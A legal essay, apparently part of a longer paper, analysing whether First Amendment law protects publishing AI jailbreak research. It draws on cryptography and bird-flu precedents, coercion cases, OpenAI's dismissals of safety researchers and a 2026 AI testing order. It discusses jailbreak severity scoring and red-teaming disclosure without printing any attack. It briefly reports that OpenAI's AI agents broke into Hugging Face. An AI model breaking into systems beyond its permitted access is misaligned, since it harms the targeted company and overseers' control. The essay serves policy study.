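The dispute over Fable 5 showed that companies and officials had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Quartz (2026) reports. The early draft that Anthropic published grades a jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

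- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has;
- how many different attacks it works for;
- how easily someone who knows it can turn it into a running attack;
- how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

If a jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, it scores zero and the assessment ends. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have been severe if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

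The last item on the list works as a publication norm, because a jailbreak gets the full score if it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The researcher in the example release could therefore raise her prompts' severity just by posting them. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but it leaves out the benefits of publication, such as letting other developers test their own models, even though Anthropic approvingly cites the view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

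The draft is not binding, but Anthropic wants developers and governments to use it when they discuss jailbreaks. An official who wanted a paper delayed could therefore cite a high score.

### The NSA and the cryptographers

American cryptographers agreed to something similar in 1981. In the late 1970s academics had begun to publish important work on encryption, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that other governments would use it to improve their codes. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its authors might be breaking the arms-export rules. The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, but withdrew it after protests.

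The NSA then tried negotiation. At its request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Most of the members came from professional societies in mathematics, computing and engineering, and the NSA's own lawyer also took part. The group considered a compulsory system backed by penalties but did not recommend it. Its report of February 1981 proposed a voluntary experiment:

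1. The NSA would tell cryptographers which kinds of paper it wanted to see, and define them as narrowly as it could.
2. An author who chose to take part would send the agency a manuscript before publishing it.
3. The agency would reply promptly with any changes it wanted and, as far as secrecy allowed, its reasons.
4. If the author disagreed, a committee of five, most of them not chosen by the NSA, would make a recommendation.
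5. The author could still publish whatever she liked.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that the NSA could do its job without restraining outside research, and that businesses and private citizens needed good encryption too.

The scheme raised no formal First Amendment problem because authors could ignore the NSA at every stage, but a professor with no government contracts could do this much more easily than a large government contractor could. In 1989 Xerox, one such contractor, sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described new encryption methods. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers had passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

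### The bird flu papers

Thirty years after the study group's report, officials made a similar request to two scientific journals. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped pay for both projects.

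In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government passed the recommendation on as a request, which neither it nor the board had power to enforce.

The editors were willing to cut details from the papers if officials found a way to send them to scientists who needed them, but no such system appeared. One obstacle was that people might have obtained the details from the government through freedom-of-information requests. Export controls were another, because research can lose its exemption once researchers accept limits on publishing it.

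In March 2012 the board examined revised manuscripts. Fouchier had clarified that none of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died of it, and the board had heard more about how the findings could help scientists watch for dangerous strains. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

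The Dutch government also told Fouchier that he needed an export licence under European Union rules to send his revised manuscript to *Science*, which has its offices in Washington. He first said he would publish without one, then applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had never needed it. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that he had, because the exemption for basic scientific research did not apply. In 2015 an appeal court set that judgment aside without deciding whether he had needed a licence, because he already had one. Section 734.7 of the American export rules normally lets authors send a manuscript to a journal without a licence.

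The American request delayed two important papers by several months without any order that a court could review. A scientist who wanted to challenge it would have had to show that NIH had threatened her funding, and there is no public evidence that it did. But the informal process let the board change its mind within four months, when it saw better information, while *The Progressive*'s injunction lasted until another newspaper's publication made it pointless.

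### Why a private refusal gives no First Amendment claim

If *Nature* had simply refused Kawaoka's paper, he could not have sued under the First Amendment. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, the 2019 ruling on private forums, shows how far this rule goes. New York City had chosen a private non-profit, Manhattan Neighborhood Network, to run the public-access channels on the local cable system. Two producers, DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez, made a film that criticised the network. The network broadcast the film but later suspended them from its services, and they claimed it had punished them for their opinions.

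The plaintiffs had a fairly strong case for treating the network as part of the government, because the city had appointed it and state rules required it to take programmes on a first-come, first-served basis. They lost five to four. The majority did not think running a public-access channel was something only governments had traditionally done. The dissenters thought the city had opened a public forum and then hired someone else to run it.

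A journal or an AI conference is much further from government than the network was, because nobody in government appoints its editors or tells them to accept papers in order of arrival. Public funding alone does not make a private body a state actor. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not a state actor when it dismissed teachers who had spoken out, even though public funds covered at least 90 per cent of its budget. An AI laboratory with large defence contracts would be in the same position as the school.

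The journal also has First Amendment rights. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised, because editors decide what goes into a newspaper. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that since the 1970s the Court has cared less about keeping information in circulation and more about editorial control. Mei is writing about social media companies and thinks the trend now stops governments from protecting the public. But on Mei's account, current law protects the decision to refuse content. So Congress probably could not help the researcher by requiring journals to publish every technically sound paper on AI safety.

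The same right also helps her if an official tries to make the journal reject her paper. The official then interferes with the editor's rights as well as hers, and the editor may be better able to prove it.

### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

A lab employee has less freedom to publish than an outside author because she has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. A court uses government power when it enforces that agreement, but the First Amendment rarely protects her from enforcement. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), newspapers printed a source's name after promising to keep it secret. The Supreme Court allowed the source to seek damages because the law on broken promises applies to everyone and the newspapers had made their promise voluntarily.

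Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but mostly for reports to the authorities. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects an employee who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Neither law clearly protects someone who gives such evidence to a private evaluator or posts it online.

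This gap may matter to three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports on 2 October that some material might have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the accounts both sides gave a week later.

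OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called the violations a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the three had shared.

The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed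 the three researchers because they put safety ahead of its short-term interests.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not given enough detail for outsiders to check its claim, and the researchers may not know everything the investigators found. Who is right does not affect the First Amendment question, because OpenAI is a private employer and may dismiss people for what they say unless a statute or contract forbids it. If the researchers sued, they would have to rely on employment law, and their case would depend heavily on whether they had shared the material with an authority named in the whistleblower laws or only with METR.

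Outside evaluators also accept limits on what they publish. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using internal data the company had provided. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Anthropic had no duty to share the data, so METR had little basis for claiming a right to publish all of it. But Anthropic's reason would justify withholding almost any good evidence about AI progress, and the company also benefits from keeping its methods secret.

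### When an official leans on the publisher

The government can be responsible for a private refusal to publish or sell a work if an official brought it about. Rhode Island had a commission to encourage morality in young people. It could not ban a book or punish anyone, but it sent distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for readers under 18, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done about the list. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein, stopped selling the listed titles and returned his stock.

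In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for four publishers who had sued over a Rhode Island commission's notices to Silverstein, their distributor. The state described the notices as advice that Silverstein was free to ignore, but the Court saw "thinly veiled threats" and treated the arrangement as an informal prior restraint. The commission had never contacted the publishers, but they could sue because it had cut off their sales by frightening their distributor. An AI researcher could make the same argument if officials frightened her web host.

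*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied this principle to a regulator with much greater power. Maria Vullo supervised insurance companies in New York. According to the NRA, she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and suggested that she would overlook other breaches of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment, even though some of the insurance policies were illegal. An official with the power to enforce the law against a company may not offer it leniency in exchange for help punishing someone's speech.

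Most people who suspect government pressure cannot describe a particular meeting and offer, as the NRA could. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. They had thousands of internal emails, and some of the officials' messages were angry. The Supreme Court still rejected the case by six votes to three, without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had begun removing such posts before much of the pressure and often used their own judgement, so the plaintiffs had not shown which removals the officials caused, or that the officials were likely to cause more.

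This is a serious obstacle for AI researchers, because laboratories and journals already have safety reasons to refuse the same material that worries the government. SpeechMap describes this problem with the filters on Fable 5. Officials may have demanded nothing about biology, they might have demanded filters if the existing ones had been weaker, or they may have made a demand that the company already met. The filters would look the same to an outsider in each case. If a company guesses what officials want and does it without being asked, a plaintiff will have no email from officials to use as evidence.

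SpeechMap argues that the law on coercion fits poorly when officials are worried about dangerous code rather than opinions. That seems right for a model's filters but less so for a paper, because an official who threatened a journal to stop an article on hacking would be trying to suppress its content, whatever his motive.

### Government money and signed agreements

When the government funds research, it can influence researchers through grant conditions instead of threats. It may generally decide what its money is spent on, but *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) limits the conditions it can attach. Congress had offered grants to groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would alienate the sex workers they wanted to help. The Supreme Court struck down the condition 6–2. It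 held that Congress could control how a group spent the grant, but could not use the grant to dictate what the group professed as its own belief outside the funded programme.

A grant for testing AI models could therefore require the researcher to follow security rules during the project. But a condition that she submit for review every AI paper she writes, including those the grant did not fund, would probably be invalid.

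The government's power to restrict publication may be limited even within a project it funds. NIH offered Stanford University a contract for research on an artificial heart device, on condition that officials could block the publication of preliminary findings. Stanford refused the condition, and in 1991 a federal trial judge in Washington, DC, held that the condition was an unconstitutional prior restraint and that its standards were too vague for scientists to follow. His decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is closer to AI research than the HIV case because it concerned scientists' own results.

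People who have worked with government secrets are in a much weaker position. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to let the agency review anything he wrote about it before publication. In 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still made him hand over all his profits, because he had broken his agreement and the CIA had a strong interest in checking such writing itself. The six justices in the majority decided this without hearing oral argument.

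Five former national-security employees later challenged the review system itself in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), complaining that the agencies' standards were vague and that reviews could take many months. Much the same faults would probably invalidate a licensing law for ordinary authors. But the Fourth Circuit upheld the system, relying on *Snepp* and asking only whether the restrictions were reasonable, given what the employees had agreed to and the secrets they had seen. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

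The researcher in the example release has signed no agreement, so *Snepp* does not apply to her. If she got a security clearance to see classified test results, she might have to sign an agreement requiring government review of her later writing on the subject. Courts generally let an agency remove only classified information, but the review could take a long time even if her writing contained none.

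### The testing programme of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that raises several of these problems together. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the NSA leads development of a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and its director decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing a model.

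The Commerce Department already ran a voluntary testing programme, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements with it. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the programme's tests had so far carried no consequences.

A First Amendment challenge would fail if the order's text were the only evidence, because a developer can decline to take part and the order contains no penalty. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, likewise stresses that the government is inviting laboratories to join, not compelling them. But Rhode Island's commission also had no formal power, so a judge would look at how officials have behaved.

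Some of that behaviour looks like pressure. Before the order, according to thezvi, the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to its Mythos model, and Anthropic complied although the legal basis for the refusal was unclear. Ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. Hale (2026) reports in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that later that month the White House publicly called on Meta to submit its models for review, as its rivals had. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to SpeechMap, the administration had asked for this, and OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

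A company considering whether to refuse would surely remember what happened to Fable 5. Ropes & Gray expects that widely adopted voluntary frameworks tend to become standards that everyone has to meet, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. The government is also a large customer. Jessica Tillipman, quoted by thezvi, argues that it can achieve much the same result as a mandatory testing law by making cooperation a condition of federal contracts. The HIV grants case suggests a limit. The government may insist on testing a model before buying it, but it would have a weaker legal case for using the contract to control what the company publishes about other products.

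None of this proves coercion. Publicly calling on Meta to join, with no stated penalty, is closer to persuasion than to Vullo's alleged offer. Companies also have their own reasons to take part, since the NSA may find faults they missed, and a company that joined willingly has no grounds to sue. Even a company that joined unwillingly would have to show that the First Amendment protects releasing a model, which is doubtful for weights. A court would probably uphold the programme unless someone produced evidence of a specific threat.

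Secrecy makes such evidence harder to find. Officials met their August deadline for the framework, but Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

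At the end of September the administration added a more public set of promises, when six companies, including Meta, signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The administration called the promises "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the commitment's goals and gave companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is still non-binding, so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law. A commitment to audits also restricts speech less than a duty to withhold results, although auditors will presumably sign confidentiality terms like METR's.

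The order applies to models, so it gives no one power over the researcher's paper, but it could still affect her indirectly. Suppose a developer lets her test a new model during the 30 days, under a contract that requires its approval for anything she publishes, and then rejects her paper. If the developer made that decision alone, she has no First Amendment claim, just as METR had none over the redactions. If an NSA official told the developer that its next government contract depended on stopping her, she would have a strong claim under *Vullo*. In the most likely case, an official remarks that the paper worries him, and the developer, which has refused similar papers before, rejects hers the next day. Under *Murthy* she would probably lose, even if the official's remark was the real reason for the rejection.

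## What the chilling-effect doctrine adds

Fear of prosecution or a lawsuit sometimes keeps an author from submitting a paper at all. This chilling effect is rarely enough to win a case by itself, as *Alexander* showed. It matters mostly as a reason for other rules: courts let some people sue before the government enforces a law, let them challenge a law for its effect on others, require clearer wording, and make prosecutors prove more about the speaker's state of mind.

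### Suing before publication

A threat of prosecution can give someone standing to sue. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing an Ohio congressman, Steve Driehaus, of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion". The billboard's owner refused to run it after Driehaus's lawyer threatened legal action. Ohio law made it a crime to publish certain false statements about candidates, and a panel of the state elections commission found probable cause that the group had violated it. Driehaus then lost the election and withdrew his complaint, and the lower courts thought the threat of prosecution had ended.

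The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Thomas (2014), in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, explained that a plaintiff may sue before the government enforces a law if:

- she intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects;
- the law arguably forbids it;
- she faces a credible threat of enforcement.

Thomas found the threat credible because the panel had already acted against the same statement, the commission handled 20 to 80 such complaints a year, and anyone could file one. Ohio also had not promised to leave the group alone. The group could sue without admitting that its statement was false, and so could a second group that had kept quiet for fear of the commission.

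Suppose a state made it a crime to publish a working jailbreak and had already prosecuted one author. The researcher in the example release has her prompts ready to post, so she could probably challenge the law without posting them. Her case would be stronger if AI companies could file complaints under the law, because a company has more reason than a prosecutor to pursue someone who has embarrassed it.

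People who fear surveillance have much more difficulty establishing standing. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs objected to an Army programme that gathered information about civilians, and the Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough. *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) involved lawyers, journalists and others who thought the government might use a surveillance law to intercept their conversations with people abroad. Some of them avoided certain emails or travelled to talk in person. The Court counted five things that would have to happen before the law harmed them, starting with a decision to target their contacts and ending with the capture of their own messages. It also held that they could not "manufacture standing merely by inflicting harm on themselves", so their travel costs did not give them standing.

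A researcher who stops emailing a co-author in Seoul because she suspects that the NSA reads her messages would probably lose in court for the same reason. The law in *Clapper* did not require or forbid any action by the plaintiffs, whereas a ban on publishing jailbreaks would directly restrict what she could publish.

### A subpoena and an unpublished program

In April 2026 the Supreme Court considered a case that fell between these two. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious charity that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions. He demanded the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of most of its donors. The lower courts dismissed the charity's lawsuit because no state court had yet ordered the charity to comply.

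The justices unanimously reversed. Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision* explains that the Court compared the subpoena to "a sword of Damocles" because the threat itself discouraged donors. Several donors had said they would have been less likely to give had they known the state might learn their names. The Court also relied on common sense about how donors behave. The case differs from *Laird* because the charity had received a demand addressed to it that warned of punishment for contempt. But King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) stresses that the Court decided only that the charity could sue, not that the subpoena was unlawful.

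The ruling could help a researcher who collects jailbreaks from anonymous contributors. If a state attorney general demanded their names, the researcher could argue that the harm began when the demand arrived, and she should ask some contributors to state that they would stop sending her material. The ruling less clearly covers a demand for her own unpublished paper, because the justices were protecting people's freedom to associate in private, and she plans to put her name on the paper anyway.

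Michael Lewellen, a software developer from Texas, has had less success. He wrote Pharos, a cryptocurrency fundraising program that passes contributions to the recipient if a campaign reaches its target in time and returns them if it doesn't. Lewellen would never control the money, but he would run a website for the program and collect fees. He has not released Pharos because federal prosecutors have charged the developers of other such programs, including Roman Storm of Tornado Cash, with running unlicensed money-transmitting businesses, a crime with a maximum sentence of five years.

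Lewellen sued in January 2025 for a declaration that publishing Pharos would be legal. Chief Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed *Lewellen v. Bondi* in March 2026 because he saw no credible threat of prosecution. According to Baker McKenzie's *Federal Court Dismisses Crypto Developer's Pre-Enforcement Challenge Relating to His Crowdfunding Tool* (2026), O'Connor thought the earlier prosecutions were essentially about money laundering, while Lewellen only wanted to run a business. He also relied on an April 2025 memorandum in which the Justice Department said it would stop pursuing some cryptocurrency services for what their users did.

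Lewellen appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. His lawyers point out in *Opening Brief of Appellant Michael Lewellen* (Norris, Wenthold and colleagues, 2026) that the department issued the memorandum after he sued, and that courts judge standing as of the date of the complaint. The memorandum also describes the new policy as discretionary and still allows charges against someone who knows of the registration requirement and wilfully ignores it, and Lewellen's suit shows that he knows of it. The department told the court that it "cannot disclaim an intent to prosecute" because it lacked information about Pharos.

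These are good arguments, and O'Connor's ruling is hard to reconcile with *Driehaus*, where officials' failure to rule out enforcement counted in the plaintiffs' favour. *Driehaus* also cites *Humanitarian Law Project*, the case about help for terrorist organisations, in which the government had charged 150 people under the law and would not rule out prosecuting the plaintiffs. But Lewellen's plan to run a website and take fees makes a prosecution more likely, which helps him show standing, and also makes his project look less like speech.

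No Fifth Circuit ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Coin Center's *Continuing the fight for developer rights with appeal to Fifth Circuit* notes that O'Connor did not decide whether publishing such software is a crime. An AI researcher could be in the same position if officials issued a reassuring memorandum about jailbreaks. It might keep her challenge out of court without protecting her, because the next attorney general could withdraw it. She could reduce this risk by describing her files precisely in her complaint, so that the government could not say it knew too little about them to give an answer.

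### Laws that are too broad or too vague

Normally, a defendant cannot escape a law by showing that applying it to somebody else would be unconstitutional. Courts make an exception, called the overbreadth doctrine, for speech, because that other person may keep quiet instead of suing. If a law restricts a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may lawfully restrict, a court can strike it down for everyone.

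A law might ban publishing "any text that causes an AI model to disregard its instructions". If the first defendant had sold prompts to a gang that he knew was attacking hospitals, the First Amendment wouldn't protect what he did. But he might still get the law struck down, because it would also cover a teacher's slide about a chatbot's mistakes and a customer's public report of a fault. This seems generous to him, and judges are wary of it. In *Hansen*, the case about encouraging illegal immigration, the Supreme Court wanted realistic examples of protected speech that the challenged law would punish.

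A vague law creates a different problem because an author may not know whether it covers her. Any criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids and must not let the police enforce it arbitrarily. Judges apply this rule more strictly to speech because cautious people avoid even lawful speech when the law is unclear. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on "indecent" and "patently offensive" material that children could see online. The Court was concerned that the law did not define these words, so an adult might not know whether he could discuss birth control.

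A ban on "dangerous capability information" would have the same fault. The researcher could not tell whether the ban covered a graph of how often the model broke in, or only the commands the model used. But she could not rely on that vagueness if she posted a complete attack, which the ban would cover on any reading. The plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* likewise lost their vagueness argument because most of what they planned was clearly "training" or "expert advice". Someone whose speech is clearly covered has to argue overbreadth instead.

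### What the speaker knew

Fear of punishment also affects what prosecutors must prove about the speaker's state of mind. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some suggesting he was watching her or wished her dead. The Colorado trial judge rejected his First Amendment defence because a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and a jury then convicted him of stalking. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court set the conviction aside by seven votes to two. The First Amendment does not protect true threats, but the state had to prove at least recklessness, meaning he was aware of a substantial risk that she would take the messages as threats and sent them anyway.

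Justice Kagan required prosecutors to prove a guilty state of mind to avoid deterring lawful speech by other people. A speaker may stay silent because she misjudges where the law draws the line, fears that a jury will, or cannot afford a defence even if she expects to win. This requirement gives her less to worry about. Kagan accepted that some people who make frightening threats will go free as a result, and she chose recklessness instead of a stricter requirement partly to limit that number.

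If Congress made it a crime to publish instructions that substantially help a cyberattack, without mentioning the author's state of mind, a researcher who honestly and reasonably thought the developer had already fixed the flaw could use *Counterman* in their defense. They would have to argue by analogy, because that case was about threats.

A recklessness standard, however, would protect AI researchers poorly. A man who sends an angry message may not have thought about how it sounds, but a careful researcher has nearly always thought about misuse and may have written a paragraph on it for ethics reviewers. A prosecutor could read that paragraph to the jury as proof that the researcher knew the risk. She could reply that recklessness normally means taking an unjustifiable risk, and that hers was justified because developers needed the result. A law that punished only authors who intended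 to help criminals, or who knew of a particular criminal recipient, would protect her much better. Under a recklessness standard, authors might stop writing about the risks of their work, which would make the research less safe.

### How much research has fear stopped?

The encryption cases contain good evidence that export controls delayed particular people. The State Department took three years to concede that Bernstein could export his paper, and Junger worried about teaching foreign students. But the thirteen people who filed statements supporting Bernstein were not a representative sample. The software vendors' complaints in the 1996 National Research Council report are some evidence of wider fear, though the vendors had a commercial interest in looser rules. Neither source shows what share of cryptographers withheld work.

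In the clearest example of a withdrawn paper, a music-industry group invited the public in September 2000 to try to remove the digital watermarks it was testing. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues did so and gave up any prize money to avoid signing a secrecy agreement. In April 2001 an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) warned them that publishing their paper could lead to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the statute the film studios used in *Corley*. They withdrew the paper from a workshop that month.

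In June, Felten and his colleagues sued the RIAA and the Justice Department in *Felten v. RIAA*. The RIAA said it had no plans to sue them, they presented the paper at another conference in August, and in November a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the case because no real dispute remained. The evidence that the threat delayed publication is unusually good, because they withdrew the paper after receiving a letter and published it once the threat had gone. But this evidence covers only one paper and a delay of about four months.

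In 2016, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, challenged the same statute, which bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works and distributing tools for doing so. He wanted to publish a book on security research that included code for breaking such locks. In *Green v. Department of Justice*, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held in 2022 that he faced no credible threat of prosecution over the book, because the government now agreed that the statute did not forbid it. In 2024 the court also rejected a challenge to the statute as a whole. Green had waited six years for the government to say that his book was lawful, and the court did not rule that the First Amendment protected it.

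In AI, most of the recent complaints are about companies. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven AI developers. They argued that rules against misuse also deter people who test models in good faith, since a company can suspend a researcher's account or threaten to sue. The artist Reid Southen, for example, lost access to the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it would reproduce frames from films. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the safe harbor they proposed. The policies show why researchers might hold back, and the signatures show that many people are worried, but we can't tell from either how many tests people abandoned.

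Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting an independent body approve researchers in advance or hear their appeals. In 2025 many of the same people also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body to pass reports to every affected developer. A company could adopt all of these measures without a change in the law, and they would probably help most AI researchers more than a victory in a First Amendment case.

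A chilling-effect claim under the First Amendment must rest on fear of the government, because the Amendment restricts only government action. The Librarian of Congress, who every three years can grant exemptions from copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks, drew a similar distinction in October 2024. She refused an exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models because the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts, not from the copyright statute.

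The two fears can overlap when a statute gives a company's rules the force of law. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to create fake profiles to test whether job websites discriminated. The websites' terms forbade this, and the academics feared that breaking the terms was a crime under the federal computer-crime law. The judge let them sue, then ruled in 2020 that breaking the terms was not a crime and dismissed the case. They no longer had to fear prosecution, but the websites could still delete their accounts. The two fears also overlapped in Felten's case. The RIAA was free under the First Amendment to send its letter, but the letter was frightening because of a law Congress had passed.

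### When deterrence is the purpose

A supporter of AI safety rules could fairly object that the rules are meant to deter people. If a law against publishing a working attack on a hospital makes an author leave the attack out, the law has worked. In law, a chilling effect is the loss of speech that the government had no right to stop. Showing one therefore requires evidence of what researchers withheld, not just evidence that they became more cautious.

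The lack of a clear rule can also deter researchers from publishing. If authors may be liable for "foreseeable misuse" and the law gives no further guidance, a researcher has to guess what a jury will think years later. She would bear all the liability for a wrong guess, while most of the benefits of publication would go to other people. Suppose a hundred researchers are each about to publish a paper, and five of the papers contain a working attack on an unrepaired system. A rule that delayed only those five papers for thirty days would affect five researchers. Vague liability might silence the same five and twenty others whose work is harmless, while a reckless author might publish anyway.

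The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a new rule is not always a loss for researchers. A precise rule is also easier to challenge before publication, because the government cannot easily argue that everything depends on the facts. But precision would not make the rule constitutional, because the rule would still be a prior restraint on the five, and the government would have to justify the delay for each.

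## How a challenge to a publication norm would proceed

A researcher who wants to challenge a publication norm in court must first work out whom to sue. Suppose AI laboratories, conferences and file-hosting websites are considering a norm for work that could materially help an attacker. Researchers would send such work to a review panel, wait up to 30 days, and leave out whatever the panel rejects. The paper, test code, jailbreak prompts and modified weights in the example release would all have to go through the panel.

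The norm could take effect in three ways. The organisations might agree on it themselves. A federal agency might urge them to adopt it and hint at consequences if they don't. Or Congress might pass a statute that makes an agency the reviewer and makes it a crime to publish without clearance. The researcher waits 30 days in each case, but her chances in court are very different.

### The private agreement

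Suppose the panel rejects all four items, so the conference and the website turn her down. If she sues them under the First Amendment, they will ask the judge to dismiss the case for lack of state action, and the judge will almost certainly do so before anyone argues about whether weights are speech or how dangerous the prompts are. A friendlier court or a more detailed complaint would not help.

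Like the newspaper in *Tornillo*, the conference also has a First Amendment right to choose what it publishes. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social-media companies remove and rank users' posts. Justice Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that even a website that accepts nearly everything can have this right.

Antitrust law might give her a better claim. Competitors can violate it by agreeing not to deal with someone, and the First Amendment doesn't excuse them. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court said that the Constitution guarantees freedom to publish, but that "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing is not" guaranteed. The newspapers in that case had shut out commercial rivals. A panel that rejects jailbreaks for safety reasons would be much easier to defend, unless she could show that the laboratories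 used it to suppress embarrassing results or hold back a competitor.

### The agency's hint

Now suppose an agency sent the conference a letter that recommended the norm and mentioned that the agency was reconsidering which conferences to fund, and the conference then adopted the norm. The researcher should sue the officials responsible for the letter, not the conference. She would claim that they coerced the conference into suppressing her work. The NRA made the same kind of claim in *Vullo*.

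She is most likely to lose on standing. After *Murthy*, she has to connect each refusal to something the officials did, because courts decide standing claim by claim. In the case about printable guns, Krause upheld the dismissal of the plaintiffs' Second Amendment claim because nobody had said the New Jersey law had stopped them from printing a gun. The researcher might have a good claim about the paper if the conference accepted a similar one in May, received the letter in June and cited the letter when it rejected hers in July. Her claim about the weights would be weak if the website had banned such files for years. To get an injunction, she must also show that the officials are likely to interfere again.

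Government pressure is easier to prove when it targets one publisher. Defense Distributed, for example, alleges that New Jersey's attorney general threatened the company and urged its internet service providers to drop it. A letter to a whole industry about good practice leaves more room for other explanations.

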